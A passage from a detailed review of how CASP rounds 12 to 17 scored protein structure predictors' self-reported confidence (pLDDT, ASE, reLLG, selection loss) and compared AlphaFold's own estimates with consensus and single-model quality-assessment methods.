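CASP's assessors scored self-estimates by deviation because users read the actual values. Edmunds and colleagues make a similar point: competitors care mainly about correlations over large datasets, while a biologist may have only one score for one model and want it to be accurate.

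One argument for correlation is that ranking is the hard part, and the scale can be adjusted afterwards. If a system's estimates were always 20 points too low, anyone who knew this could add 20 and have perfect estimates. The errors in the second row are harder to remove. Those estimates average 4.6 points too high, and subtracting 4.6 from each still leaves an RMS deviation of 7.4. But adjusting the scale requires solved structures on which to measure the offset, and it works only if the offset is the same for the next protein.

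In practice, the choice of measure changes who wins. In their slides for the CASP15 conference, Studer, Tauriello and Schwede, in *CASP15 EMA*, list a different top group for single-chain self-estimates under Pearson's r, under the ASE, under the ROC area and under a related measure called the precision-recall area, though many groups had scores close to the top. (Simpkin and colleagues describe the ASE as a correlation between stated and actual errors, but its formula contains only differences.)

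CASP16 judged outside methods by a different standard. To rank third-party estimates for whole complexes, Fadini and colleagues combined both correlations, the ROC area and selection loss, which measures how good a method's first choice is. Adding or subtracting 20 points from every estimate changes none of these measures. An outside method could therefore finish first even if its scores were far from the measured values, whereas a self-estimate with the same fault would do badly. CASP12 was stricter because its assessors also compared third-party scores for whole models with the measured values and reported the average absolute difference.

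Other measures, such as the Brier score and the expected calibration error, evaluate stated probabilities. They don't apply directly to pLDDT, which is a predicted score, not a probability of being right.

### What a predictor gains by reporting

A scoring rule can influence what a predictor reports, even if its predicted probabilities stay the same. In the earlier example, a residue has a probability of 0.7 of scoring 91, 0.2 of scoring 71 and 0.1 of scoring 31. Its pLDDT is the mean, 81, but the median is 91 because that score has more than half of the probability.

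If the probabilities are correct, a report of 91 will be off by 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 10 points on average, and a report of 81 by 14. The ASE uses absolute deviations, so it favours 91. Squared deviations would favour 81, since they average 340 for that report and 440 for 91. In general, reporting the median minimises the expected absolute deviation, and the mean minimises the expected squared deviation. The two constant rows in the table show the same effect, since 80 is the median of the five true values and 73 is their mean.

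This makes the RMS deviation a better match for what AlphaFold2 reports. It also seems better for users, because a system tuned for the ASE could raise its stated confidence from 81 to 91 and so hide the one-in-ten chance that the residue is badly wrong. There is no sign that this mattered in CASP16, where Fadini and colleagues found that switching between the two deviations had a negligible effect on group rankings.

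Averaging over a whole protein can also hide a dangerous mistake that affects only a few residues. Suppose a model has 200 residues, and the stated confidence is off by 2 points for 190 of them. The other 10 form a loop with a stated confidence of 90 and a measured lDDT of 30. The ASE is 95.1, which looks excellent, and is the same as for a model whose estimates are all off by 4.9 points. The RMS deviations differ, at 13.6 for the model with the bad loop and 4.9 for the other. Neither formula accounts for the direction of the error, so overstating a residue's accuracy by 60 points has the same effect on either measure as understating it by 60, although overstating it is usually worse for a user.

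On an easy target, both kinds of deviation can be small even when the estimates carry no information about the model. If every residue has an lDDT between 88 and 94, a system that always reports 90 is never off by more than 4 points, so its ASE is at least 96. An assessor can check for this by comparing a system's squared error with that of the best constant. In the five-residue example, the estimates in the second row have a mean squared error of 75.8, compared with 416 for the best constant, 73, so they remove about 82% of the constant's error. On an easy target, the constant leaves little error to remove, so a good score is weak evidence that the estimates are informative.

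A predictor can also get a high ASE with a poor model. Under the ångström formula, a model whose residues are all 40 Å out of place scores 100 if the stated errors are all 40 Å, and about 98 if the stated errors are all 25 Å. The high score is appropriate because the stated errors give the user fair warning that the model is poor. Croll and colleagues tested whether groups could climb the overall ranking by attaching large errors to bad models. When they recalculated the CASP13 ranking without the ASE, three of the top five groups stayed in the top five. They concluded that stating large errors on inaccurate models did not dramatically improve a group's rank.

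### Scoring confidence by its use

Crystallography offers a way to score confidence in which a constant estimate earns nothing. In molecular replacement, a program can give each atom a weight that depends on its expected error. Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, give the conversion from a stated error σ to a B factor:

B = (8π²/3) × σ²

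An estimated error of 1 Å becomes a B factor of about 26 Å², and one of 3 Å becomes about 237 Å². A high B factor spreads an atom's density over the places it might be, so a doubtful atom has less influence on fine detail. Millán and colleagues calculated each model's usefulness twice, once with these B factors and once with the same B factor for every atom. The difference is how much the confidence estimates add. A system that gives every atom the same confidence adds zero, even on an easy target.

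Weighting a model by its stated errors can greatly raise its score. For one CASP13 target, T1002-D3, the best model without weights scored 1,053 for agreement with the X-ray data. Another group's model scored 989 without weights and 3,186 with them, because the group had correctly estimated which parts were unreliable.

At first this kind of scoring required the X-ray data, which crystallographers could not always share before publication. It also failed when stated errors were very large, so CASP13 gave a score of zero to any model with a median stated error above 3 Å. For CASP14, Millán and colleagues introduced the relative expected log-likelihood gain (reLLG), which requires only the coordinates of the model and the reference structure. It compares the model's expected agreement with that of a nearly ideal model with an RMS error of 0.4 Å, about as close as two crystal forms of the same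 protein usually come. The reLLG also works for cryo-EM and NMR targets. CASP16 used the gain in reLLG as a second measure of pLDDT, alongside the RMS deviation.

Millán and colleagues point out that changing the average B factor of a model doesn't affect the gain in reLLG. The gain depends on how the B factors differ between atoms, which makes it closer to a ranking measure, so a good score doesn't show that the confidence values are right in absolute terms. The measure also reflects only one use of those values, in crystallography. A biologist deciding whether to trust one side chain may need information that crystallographic weights don't capture.

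### Why all five models count

Each group numbers its models of a target in order of preference. Assessors often look only at the first model when they rank groups by the accuracy of their structures. In CASP16, Fadini and colleagues scored the self-estimates for all five of a group's models, reasoning that a predictor should be able to state a model's accuracy whether the model is good or bad.

Scoring only each group's first model would make a system that is always confident look better than it is, because the first model is the one the group expects to be right. The fourth and fifth models are more likely to contain errors, so scoring them tests whether confidence falls when accuracy does. The more similar the models are, the less this helps, and five nearly identical models test the confidence hardly more than one would because they contain the same errors.

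A group also states its confidence through the order in which it numbers its models. With five models, a random choice puts the best one first 20% of the time, and Simpkin and colleagues compared each group's success rate with that figure. The success rate can be unfair to a system whose five models are almost the same, as is common with AlphaFold2, because ranking a very slightly less accurate model first counts as a complete failure.

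Selection loss is the accuracy of the best model available minus the accuracy of the model that the estimator rated highest. If the best model scores 80 and the chosen one 79, the loss is 1, even if several other models score between them. In the CASP12 assessment, a loss of up to 2 points counted as a success and one of more than 10 as a failure. The assessors used several accuracy scores, including GDT_TS, the average percentage of residues that fit the reference structure to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. They excluded targets for which no model reached 40% of the maximum possible score, because choosing the best of several useless models has no practical value.

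For CASP16, Fadini and colleagues extended the idea to choosing five models from a pool of up to 8,040 made by MassiveFold. They compared the first model chosen with the best in the pool, the second with the second best, and so on, and added up the five differences. If the top 1,000 models have the same score, any five of them count as a perfect choice. Like correlation, selection loss depends only on the order in which the estimator ranks the models. An estimator that rates the best model 30 and all others lower has a loss of zero, although a user who saw the 30 would probably discard the model.

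### How z-scores turn errors into ranks

An average deviation of 8 points may be good on a hard target and bad on an easy one. CASP's assessors therefore convert each result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it is better or worse than the mean for that target. They first remove results more than two standard deviations worse than the mean, then recalculate the mean and standard deviation. In most CASP rankings, including the one for pLDDT in CASP16, they then set every negative z-score to zero. A group's rank depends on its z-scores across all targets.

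This procedure discards the absolute size of the errors. On a hard target where the average deviation is 10 points and the standard deviation is 2, a group with a deviation of 8 has a z-score of 1. On an easy target where the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a group with a deviation of 2.8 has the same z-score. The first group beat the average by 2 points, but the second beat it by only 0.2, which no user would notice. If every group were badly overconfident on some target, the least overconfident group would still have a positive z-score.

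Setting negative values to zero also makes bad failures count for less. On the hard target, groups with deviations of 12 and 30 both receive zero, as does a group that submitted nothing. However, CASP16 ranked only groups that covered at least 80% of the 93 evaluation units. Croll and colleagues explain that the aim is to reduce the penalty for predictors who try new methods. This is a sensible way to encourage invention, but people who rely on the confidence scores need to know how bad the failures are.

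The choice of floor can decide which group comes first. For example, one group might have a z-score of 0.5 on each of ten targets, while a second has 1 on six of them and −5 on the other four. If negative values are set to zero, the second group wins by 6 to 5. Millán and colleagues set the floor at −2 for their CASP14 ranking and gave missing models the same score. With that floor, the first group still has 5 points, but the second falls to −2.

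These z-scores also count toward the overall ranking of groups. The ASE made up a third of the formula for template-based targets in CASP13. In CASP15, after the assessors added more measures of the structure itself, it made up a fifth. A group could therefore rank high overall with mediocre confidence estimates if its structures were good enough. Studer and colleagues note in their CASP15 slides that the groups with the most accurate models were not the best at judging them.

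## How accurate were the self-reported scores in the blind rounds?

CASP has published results for two rounds since it adopted pLDDT. In 2022, unmodified AlphaFold2 gave some of the most accurate self-estimates, and in 2024 AlphaFold3 gave the most accurate ones. Most of these results are rankings, which show whose confidence scores are more reliable but not how many points a typical pLDDT is off by.

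### CASP14 (2020): the wrong format

AlphaFold2's first blind test, CASP14, provides little evidence about the accuracy of its pLDDT, because the organizers still asked for expected errors in ångströms. The accuracy self-estimate (ASE) made up a quarter of the overall CASP14 score, according to the formula that Simpkin and colleagues reproduce. AlphaFold2's wide winning margin doesn't show how well it did on the ASE, because the overall score is a weighted sum of z-scores. A group with 3 on every other measure and 0 on the ASE would total 2.25, and would still beat a group with 2 on everything.

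A good ASE is also weaker evidence when the models are accurate, and the best CASP14 models of single proteins had a median GDT_TS above 90. The developers' retrospective test on 10,795 chains is therefore more direct evidence about pLDDT than AlphaFold2's CASP14 win.

### CASP15 (2022): plain AlphaFold2 among the best

In CASP15, 132 groups submitted models for 112 evaluation units from 77 single-chain targets. Simpkin and colleagues left out three units whose cryo-EM maps were too coarse, and assessed the 118 groups that had attempted at least ten units. Of the remaining 109 units, 47 were easy cases with a known related structure to build on, and 39 were "free modelling" cases without one.

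Several entries served as controls, some running AlphaFold2 as DeepMind had released it and others using ColabFold, a public service built around AlphaFold2. Simpkin and colleagues ranked all groups by their median z-score on the ASE and found the controls' estimates among the most accurate. The controls' structures were good but not the best, with a median GDT_TS of 86.7 for ColabFold and 85.9 for the standard AlphaFold2 run, compared with 89.7 for the overall winner, PEZYFoldings.

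Most of the groups with better structures had also used AlphaFold2, but had searched more databases for related sequences and chosen among more models. These steps did not give them a similar lead in the accuracy of their confidence scores. This may be because some groups changed the structures AlphaFold2 produced. The second-place group, UM-TBM, used AlphaFold2's predictions to guide its own simulations, so a pLDDT computed for the original prediction would not be the right estimate of the final structure's accuracy.

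ESMFold's self-reported scores were slightly less accurate than those of the AlphaFold2 controls. Instead of an alignment of related sequences, ESMFold uses a protein language model, a network that has learned patterns from millions of individual sequences. Simpkin and colleagues advise users of the ESM Metagenomic Atlas, a large public database of ESMFold's predictions, to keep this difference in accuracy in mind.

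This comparison is slightly uneven because each group rates its own models. ESMFold found the correct overall shape for 77% of the units it attempted, compared with 85% for the AlphaFold2 controls, and ESMFold's median GDT_TS was only 77.7. Self-assessment is harder for a system with more mediocre models, because it must estimate how inaccurate each region is. ESMFold's lower score may partly reflect the quality of its structures, not just how well it estimates their accuracy.

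A system could also misjudge its models of the hardest proteins with little effect on its median z-score. These were the 18 of 109 units for which most groups' models scored below 50 on GDT_TS. Seventeen were free-modelling cases, and seven came from viruses, whose sequences change so fast that relatives are hard to find. AlphaFold2's good result in CASP15 therefore mainly concerns proteins that it predicts well.

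Groups did worse at ranking their own five models. Only about two thirds placed the best model first more often than the 20% expected by chance. PEZYFoldings and ColabFold were both slightly below 20%, though this may not matter much for ColabFold because its five models are often nearly identical.

### CASP16 (2024): AlphaFold3 and the per-atom values

Only four groups gave a separate pLDDT for each atom in CASP15, but this was common by CASP16. Fadini and colleagues assessed self-estimates from 54 groups on 93 evaluation units, and 25 groups supplied per-atom values for at least half of their models. All the best results came from these 25 groups.

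Scoring each atom separately could explain better accuracy. For example, if a residue has four backbone atoms with an lDDT of 90 and four side-chain atoms with an lDDT of 50, a single pLDDT of 70 matches the residue's average but is off by 20 points for every atom. A predictor that gives the backbone atoms 90 and the side-chain atoms 50 makes no error.

Finer detail can't be the whole explanation, because the same groups also led when the assessors averaged the atom values in each residue and scored only the average. Fadini and colleagues contacted the top groups and found that all of them had used AlphaFold3. They also found that groups with a larger share of per-atom models, and so presumably more AlphaFold3 models, tended to estimate their own accuracy better. AF3-Server, an entry that submitted only AlphaFold3 models, came second on the per-residue measure. Fadini and colleagues concluded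 that AlphaFold3 estimates its accuracy better than AlphaFold2 does, and that per-atom values account for part of the improvement. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the separate assessment of single-protein models, also found AlphaFold3 superior, "particularly in confidence estimation and model selection".

The conference slides *EMA assessment for CASP16*, by Read, Studer and Fadini, list the top 20 groups on each measure. A ColabFold baseline, representing plain AlphaFold2, is 20th of 54 per residue and missing from the per-atom list. AlphaFold2 was no worse at judging its models than in 2022, but a z-score compares a group with the others in the same round, and many of the others had switched to a better system.

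As with ESMFold, some of AlphaFold3's advantage may come from its structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that AlphaFold3 and ColabFold had the same median GDT_TS on single proteins in CASP16, but ColabFold had more failures and scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold3 on seven targets. A system that produces fewer bad models has fewer chances to give one a high confidence score, so its average deviation could be lower even if its confidence scores were no better at identifying bad models.

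### The PLMFold case

Fadini and colleagues reported that PLMFold was the only group to finish ahead of AF3-Server on both measures. PLMFold had started from AlphaFold3's confidence values, so its lead suggested it had found a way to improve them. The assessors wrote in their conference slides that PLMFold "could be doing something interesting".

By the time they published, Fadini and colleagues had come to doubt that PLMFold's confidence estimates were really better than AF3-Server's. They discussed the method with members of the PLMFold group and found nothing in it that would explain better estimates. When they removed the top three of the 93 targets, PLMFold's advantage disappeared, and they concluded that it could largely be random.

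A few targets can decide a close ranking. If one group leads another by 0.03 in mean z-score over 93 targets, its total lead is about 2.8 points. An advantage of less than one standard deviation on each of three targets could account for all of it.

Removing a leader's best targets is a harsh test, since it will shrink any lead. A fairer test would be to draw many random samples from the 93 targets and count how often PLMFold still came first. Even so, a real improvement to the confidence values should show up on more than 3% of the targets. At least one group is also likely to beat AF3-Server by luck when about two dozen groups submit slightly different versions of the same system's output.

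### How many points off?

The CASP16 rankings don't show how accurate the self-reported scores were, because they use z-scores, which measure how far each group was from the mean. Fadini and colleagues rank the groups by z-score, the slides show mean z-scores, and CASP's *EMA Prediction*, the results page for accuracy estimates, lists groups by combined z-scores. The charts in the slides end at 0.8 for the per-atom measure and 0.6 for the per-residue measure, so even the leading group was on average less than one standard deviation better than the mean. The charts don't give the size of that standard deviation, so readers can't convert the lead into points. Fadini and colleagues have made their data and code public, so anyone could calculate the standard deviation.

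Kryshtafovych and colleagues give one result on the lDDT scale. For each of 24 single-protein targets, they measured how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the model with the highest AlphaFold2 confidence from a MassiveFold pool of about 8,040 models. The median loss was about 0.02, or 2 points out of 100. This is a good result, because they used only targets where the models differed by more than 20 points, so a careless choice could have lost much more accuracy. But this loss depends only on how the confidence scores rank the models, so it doesn't show how far off the scores were.

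Even an ideal self-estimate would not reach a deviation of zero, because the experiment can change a protein's shape. Simpkin and colleagues searched the more accurate CASP15 models (GDT_TS above 80) for stretches of at least three residues with an average error of 3 Å or more. About 40% of these stretches lay where the protein touched a neighbouring molecule in the crystal or another chain. Such contacts can push a loop out of the position it would have in solution. A high pLDDT for that loop would then count as an error, even though the model may match the protein's shape in solution.

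### Do the scores help to solve structures?

CASP16 also scored the self-estimates by the gain in reLLG, a measure of how useful a model is for solving a structure. The reLLG estimates the share of an ideal model's log-likelihood gain (LLG) that a model would achieve. In a real search with crystallographic or cryo-EM data, an LLG above about 60 usually means the model is correctly placed.

The assessors calculated the reLLG without weights, with weights based on each residue's average pLDDT, and with weights based on each atom's pLDDT. The table shows the averages for AF3-Server. The last column is an invented example that treats the reLLG as a percentage and assumes an ideal model would have an LLG of 400.

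| Weights | Mean reLLG | Gain over no weights | LLG if the ideal is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.0 | – | 52 |
| one pLDDT per residue | 16.3 | 25% | 65 |
| one pLDDT per atom | 17.6 | 35% | 70 |

In this example, the unweighted model would score below the threshold of 60, and either kind of weighting would raise it above. The atom positions are the same in all three rows, so the whole difference comes from the confidence scores. The per-atom values contribute 1.3 of the total gain of 4.6, a little over a quarter.

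Across all groups, Fadini and colleagues found an average gain of about 15%, less than half of AF3-Server's 35%. This suggests that having fewer bad models only partly explains AlphaFold3's advantage in the ranking, because giving every atom the same high score produces no gain. The comparison is imperfect because a model with a mixture of good and bad regions can gain more from weights than one that is equally accurate throughout. The reLLG is also an expected value, so it shows that the weights should help on average, not that a particular structure would have remained unsolved without them.

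In CASP15, Simpkin and colleagues used real X-ray data for 17 targets. They removed every residue with a pLDDT below 70, superimposed the rest of the model on the known structure, and measured the LLG. They did not correct the few entries that apparently used the wrong scale, so a group that wrote 0.9 instead of 90 would have lost its entire model, however accurate it was.

### Many entries, few systems

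Fadini and colleagues found little evidence that the 54 groups in CASP16 had used their own algorithms to change AlphaFold's confidence values, either the local pLDDT or the global pTM and ipTM. Most of the best groups reported AlphaFold3's values unchanged, described in the slides as "unadulterated AF3". Groups did work on other parts of the process. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, those that slightly outperformed AlphaFold usually did so through better alignments, more sampling or a combination with physics-based methods.

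Some laboratories also submitted several entries. In the slides' per-residue list, five of the top 20 entries have names beginning with MULTICOM, four with GuijunLab and two with GHZ.

Copied scores make a ranking hard to interpret. If 25 groups copied AlphaFold3's values, with a deviation of 8 points, and the other 29 copied AlphaFold2's, with a deviation of 10, the 25 would each have a z-score of about 1.1 and the 29 would each have zero. The ranking would show only which groups had used AlphaFold3. One of the 25 would still come first because of small chance differences, such as those from different random starting points.

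The number of groups therefore adds little to the evidence about AlphaFold3. The number of targets matters more, because each of the 93 units was another test of its confidence scores. CASP16 tested two or three confidence systems thoroughly but gave little evidence about whether anyone else could build a better one.

Fadini and colleagues recommended that CASP17 score local self-estimates only for groups that do more than pass on someone else's values. This would reward new work, whereas under the current ranking a group that copies AlphaFold3 is almost certain to do well. But organisers would have to decide how much a group must change before its values count as its own, and a trivial adjustment could qualify. They would also need to keep an unmodified AlphaFold entry as a control, since only the comparison with AF3-Server showed how small PLMFold's apparent improvement was.

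### CASP17 (2026): new kinds of molecule

No CASP17 figures for self-estimates are available yet, although the conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. The first public account of results, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* by Mao and Yang (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, covers only a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Mao and Yang report that the team took several first places, including first on all three sets of models in accuracy estimation for protein complexes and single nucleic acids. Their information comes from the supercomputer centre itself and gives only ranks, with no error values and no indication of how well predictors judged their own models.

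CASP describes the accuracy estimates that model builders supply for proteins as consistently reliable. That judgment is based largely on single proteins, for which current systems rarely fail. In CASP16, the assessors of single proteins found that at least one group had predicted the correct fold for every evaluation unit. The main change to self-estimates in that round was that predictors also had to judge their models of nucleic acids, complexes containing nucleic acids, and proteins with small molecules bound.

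RNA will be a harder test. In CASP16, almost all models of RNA were poor unless a related structure was available, so a trustworthy system should have reported low confidence most of the time. Local scores may also be misleading for RNA, because a system could correctly report high local accuracy in the helices of a model whose overall shape is wrong. Predictors usually got the standard base pairs right, and with them many of the double helices, but not the unusual pairs. For target R1205, the closest model reproduced nearly all of the standard pairs and none of the six unusual ones.

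Good self-estimates would be immediately useful for placing small molecules. AlphaFold3, which the organisers ran as a control in CASP16, placed them with a median error of just over 1 Å, but some large failures raised the average to nearly 2 Å. For almost every target, at least one group had an accurate answer. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that running several methods could give better results in practice if reliable accuracy estimates were available. Users would then know when to prefer another system's answer to AlphaFold3's.

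There should be plenty of data. CASP's mid-season count lists 35 RNA targets released and 9,743 RNA models from 103 groups, compared with 3,371 models of single protein chains from 99 groups. It is less clear how the organisers will score the new self-estimates. CASP lists assessors for immune complexes, difficult proteins, ligands, RNA and ensembles, but none specifically for accuracy estimation, and its description of the round mentions no restriction on groups that reuse AlphaFold's values.

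## Do outside judges know better than the system that made the model?

CASP has tested methods for rating other groups' models since its 2006 round, CASP7. In their assessment of CASP12, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no papers devoted to such methods before 2006 and about a hundred from the next ten years. These methods were needed because a biologist with models from several servers had to choose one. By CASP12, automatic servers typically submitted more than 200 models for a target.

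### Judging a model by its resemblance to others

A consensus method rates a model by how closely it resembles the other models of the same target. Roy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Combining pairwise structural similarity and deep learning interface contact prediction*, use the average TM-score between a model and each of the others:

consensus score of model i = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ TM-score(i, j), for every j other than i

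where n is the number of models in the pool. The formula contains nothing about chemistry or the protein's sequence. It works because correct models all resemble the true structure, and therefore one another, while incorrect models can be wrong in many different ways.

Suppose a pool has ten models. Six are nearly correct and have a TM-score of 0.9 with one another. The other four are each wrong in a different way and have a TM-score of 0.3 with every other model. Each good model has a consensus score of (5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/9 = 0.63, and each bad one has 0.30, so the good models correctly rank above the bad ones.

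Now suppose that only three models are nearly correct and the other seven share the same error. The seven have a TM-score of 0.86 with one another and 0.5 with the good models. Each bad model has a consensus score of (6 × 0.86 + 3 × 0.5)/9 = 0.74, and each good one has 0.59, so the method ranks every bad model above every good one.

In CASP15, MULTICOM_qa, a method entered by Roy and colleagues that relied mainly on consensus, chose an inaccurate model of T1121o, a complex of two identical chains. Most of the models in the pool had a true TM-score between 0.50 and 0.55 and were very similar to one another, with an average pairwise TM-score of 0.86. Better models existed, some with scores above 0.8. The chosen model came from the large, inaccurate group and scored 0.35 below the best one. It had one of the complex's two interfaces right and the other wrong. Across the whole pool, MULTICOM_qa's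 estimates had a correlation of −0.39 with the true scores.

The majority may have been partly right about this protein. Studer and colleagues ask in their slides whether its flexibility explains the failure, because the experiment had captured only a closed, inactive state and nobody had yet seen the open state that the protein is thought to adopt. If flexibility is the explanation, the models might have agreed on a real shape that the reference structure doesn't show.

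A user can't detect this kind of failure by checking how well the models agree. Across 36 CASP15 complexes, Roy and colleagues found that the average similarity of the models in a pool barely correlated with their method's success (about 0.1). High similarity helps the method when the models are right but hurts it when they are wrong. Success correlated much more strongly with the skew of the models' accuracy (−0.73). The method did badly when most models clustered at low accuracy and only a few were much better. But calculating the skew requires the reference structure.

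### Judging a model on its own

A single-model method needs only the model it is rating. It may check whether the bond angles and the contacts between residues are typical of known structures, or whether the helices and buried residues match those that other programs predict from the sequence. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP13* (Cheng, Choe and colleagues, 2019) describes several such methods, which usually combine many checks into one score with a formula or a neural network. One of them, ProQ4, was trained on pairs of models of the same target to score both models and predict which was better.

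Quasi-single-model methods generate their own models of the target and measure how closely the model being assessed resembles them. A user with only one model can run such a method, but its score still depends on agreement between models.

In theory a single-model method can find the one good model in a bad pool, because its score for a model doesn't depend on the others. For years these methods were too weak to do this reliably. For CASP9 in 2010, the organisers wrote a simple consensus method and have entered it, unchanged, in later rounds as a baseline. If a new method improves relative to this baseline, easier targets are unlikely to be the reason. In CASP11, consensus methods took the first seven places for predicting a model's actual accuracy scores, and no other kind of method had an average error below 10 points on GDT_TS.

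### The two-stage test and the results of CASP12

A developer may describe a method as single-model even though it also uses other models. To check for this, CASP used to release the models in two stages. In CASP12, estimators first received 20 models of each target, selected to cover the full range of quality. After they returned their scores, the organisers released a set of 150, which included some of the same models. A method that scores each model independently should give a repeated model the same score both times, while a consensus method will usually give it a different score because it compares the model with a different set.

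Twelve of the 42 methods gave identical scores in both stages, and another 14 changed their scores by 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining 16 changed theirs by more than 0.03. Going by the developers' own descriptions, those 16 included all but one of the consensus methods and none of the single-model methods. Some quasi-single-model methods were also among the 16, while others changed their scores little or not at all.

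Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the best kind of method depended on the task.

| Task in CASP12 | Leading kind of method | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| choose the best of 150 models | single-model | average loss of 5.0 GDT_TS points |
| predict a model's GDT_TS | consensus, by 1.6 points | average error slightly above 5 points |
| separate good models from bad | consensus | eight of the top ten places |
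| predict the error of each residue | consensus | average accuracy score (ASE) above 80 |

Consensus methods are at a disadvantage when choosing the best model because they favour models near the centre of the pool, and the best model is often some distance from it. For target T0866, the best model was far better than the average, and the best estimators still picked it out of 150. A single-model method was best or tied for best on 41 of the 52 targets in this analysis.

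Single-model methods predicted absolute accuracy less well because their scores varied too little from target to target. On the easiest target, T0867, half of the models had a GDT_TS above 95.9, but the median estimate from single-model methods was 67.5, so a user who took these scores literally would reject excellent models.

In the 2016 round, using the single-model method SVMQA to pick from the servers' models would have beaten the best server by 7% on easier targets and 13% on harder ones. A perfect selector would have beaten every group, including those with human experts. Better selection could therefore raise accuracy without a better structure predictor.

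CASP13 drew 52 groups, and Cheng and colleagues report that deep learning brought small but clear progress. They were participants describing their own methods, but they also tested the best CASP12 methods on the new targets, and several new methods did better. Single-model methods did relatively better than consensus methods when scored by lDDT or by CAD, which compares the areas over which residues touch. Both measures reward correct local detail. A pool of models can agree on the overall fold and still have many details wrong, which may be why agreement was less useful on these measures.

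### Why CASP stopped asking about single proteins

The reason for using outside judges changed when AlphaFold2 began to supply a good estimate of accuracy with every model. Studer and colleagues report that single-model methods had improved further by CASP14 and that consensus methods were still strong at rating individual residues. A naive consensus baseline was among the top performers on that task, so years of more elaborate work had gained little there. After CASP14, the organisers dropped the general category for single proteins and asked outside methods to rate complexes instead. In its description of the categories for the 2024 round, CASP explains that model builders' own estimates had been "consistently more reliable".

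Studer and colleagues tested this on CASP15's single-chain models by calculating how well a consensus method would have rated each group's models. The top groups would have gained nothing by using it in place of their own estimates. However, agreement between groups' models was weaker evidence of accuracy than in earlier rounds, because most good models now came from versions of AlphaFold2 rather than from unrelated programs.

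Outside judges could help more with complexes, because structure predictors still made many mistakes at interfaces and their self-estimates were less accurate there. In CASP15, predictors found it easiest to estimate accuracy in a protein's core and hardest at an interface.

### Whole complexes and their interfaces

In CASP15, outside estimators gave each complex one score for its overall shape and one for its interfaces, and also rated each interface residue. The assessors used more than 10,000 models of 40 targets. MULTICOM_qa came first for overall shape, despite its failure on T1121o, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true TM-scores. Fadini and colleagues note that ipTM values were not consistently available to the assessors, so the round did not show whether outside estimators could beat the systems' own scores.

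CASP16 repeated the two tasks under the names QMODE1, for whole complexes, and QMODE2, for interface residues. In QMODE1, the assessors entered a plain consensus baseline, which gives each model its average similarity to all the others. It finished near the top, as it had in CASP15, and the few methods that beat it all used consensus to some degree. The organisers' overview is less favourable to the entrants. In it, Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked only at how much interface accuracy a user would lose by taking each method's first choice. The baseline had a median loss of about 0.1 on the QS-score, which measures the share of interface contacts that two structures have in common and runs from 0 to 1. The best entrant, ModFOLDdock2, did slightly worse.

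A strong baseline of this kind needs hundreds of models, preferably from many different programs. Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues (2025) say in *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16* that such a collection is rarely available outside CASP, so the baseline is of little use there. They therefore find it reassuring that MIEnsembles-Server, a quasi-single-model method, came first for overall shape and second for interfaces.

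MIEnsembles-Server generates its reference models with DMFold, which is built around a modified AlphaFold2. For a complex, DMFold makes 100 models from each of several sequence alignments, and the estimator keeps five of the best. A statistical model then predicts the accuracy of the model under test from its similarity to these five and to known structures, along with scores from two outside programs. On target H1213, all five references had TM-scores of about 0.94 or higher, and the estimator chose a model within about 0.01 of the best in the pool.

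Its developers say the method depends heavily on good references. If AlphaFold2 makes the same mistake in the references and in the model under test, the model will look accurate. The estimator is an outside judge in that it didn't make the model, but it may miss the same errors as the system that did.

Estimates for individual interface residues improved more clearly between the two rounds. For each target, the assessors calculated the correlation between estimated and measured lDDT. The average for the leading groups rose from 0.50 in CASP15 to 0.67 in CASP16. The CASP16 average was 0.72 with the version of lDDT that also penalises false contacts between chains. For PatchDockQ, which applies DockQ's idea to the area around one residue, the average rose from 0.41 to 0.76. Part of the gain may not come from better methods, because the targets and models had changed and a high correlation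 is easier to reach when the models vary more in quality. However, the gains appeared on all four measures, and the assessors regard the improvement as clear.

Consensus methods took the first four places on this task too. ModFOLDdock2S, a quasi-single-model method, came fifth, and GuijunLab-PAthreader, the best method that used only the model itself, came sixth. Someone with a single model to check would have had to use one of those two.

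CASP no longer releases models in two stages, so assessors rely more on developers' descriptions to tell these kinds of method apart. Fadini and colleagues recommended that CASP17 bring back the two-stage release or at least ask predictors which kind of method they used.

### Choosing five models out of 8,000

In QMODE3, the third task in CASP16, participants chose five models from a MassiveFold pool, which is closer to a problem that users face. Every model in a pool came from AlphaFold2 with its own confidence scores, so the assessors could directly compare outside judges with the simple rule of taking the models with the highest scores.

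The assessors scored each choice by a weighted sum of several accuracy measures, because many of the measures overlap and an unweighted sum would count the same error several times. They then rescaled the results for each target so that the best group received 0 and the worst received 1.

By this scoring, most groups beat AlphaFold2's own scores on single proteins and on homomers, which are complexes of identical chains. On heteromers, which contain different chains, AlphaFold2's ipTM and pTM did better than the groups. This is a poor result for outside judges, since complexes were the reason for keeping the category.

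Even the result for single proteins depends on the measure of success. In the organisers' overview, the best independent methods had a median selection loss of 0.05 lDDT, compared with 0.02 for AlphaFold2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that it is hard for third-party methods to beat estimates produced while building the model.

Differences between the two analyses could explain the disagreement. The organisers left out targets whose models were all of similar accuracy, while the assessors included them. Because the assessors rescaled each target from 0 to 1, a group could gain as much by choosing slightly better models from an almost uniform pool as by avoiding a bad mistake on a hard target. The organisers' measure, lDDT, suits AlphaFold2 because its confidence score, pLDDT, is a prediction of lDDT. The organisers' result is more relevant to a user who mainly wants to avoid a bad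 choice, since it covers only the targets where a bad choice was possible.

According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, many of the more successful methods for single proteins in this task used MassiveFold's pLDDT, or a slightly modified version of it, so they were not fully outside judges.

Selection could still improve a lot. For each target, Fadini and colleagues took the best selection that any group had made and found its true rank in the pool. The average rank was 147 by TM-score, or 62 by average DockQ for complexes. These ranks are within the top 2% and top 1% of a pool of 8,040, but they come from choosing the most successful group for each target once the results were known, which no user can do.

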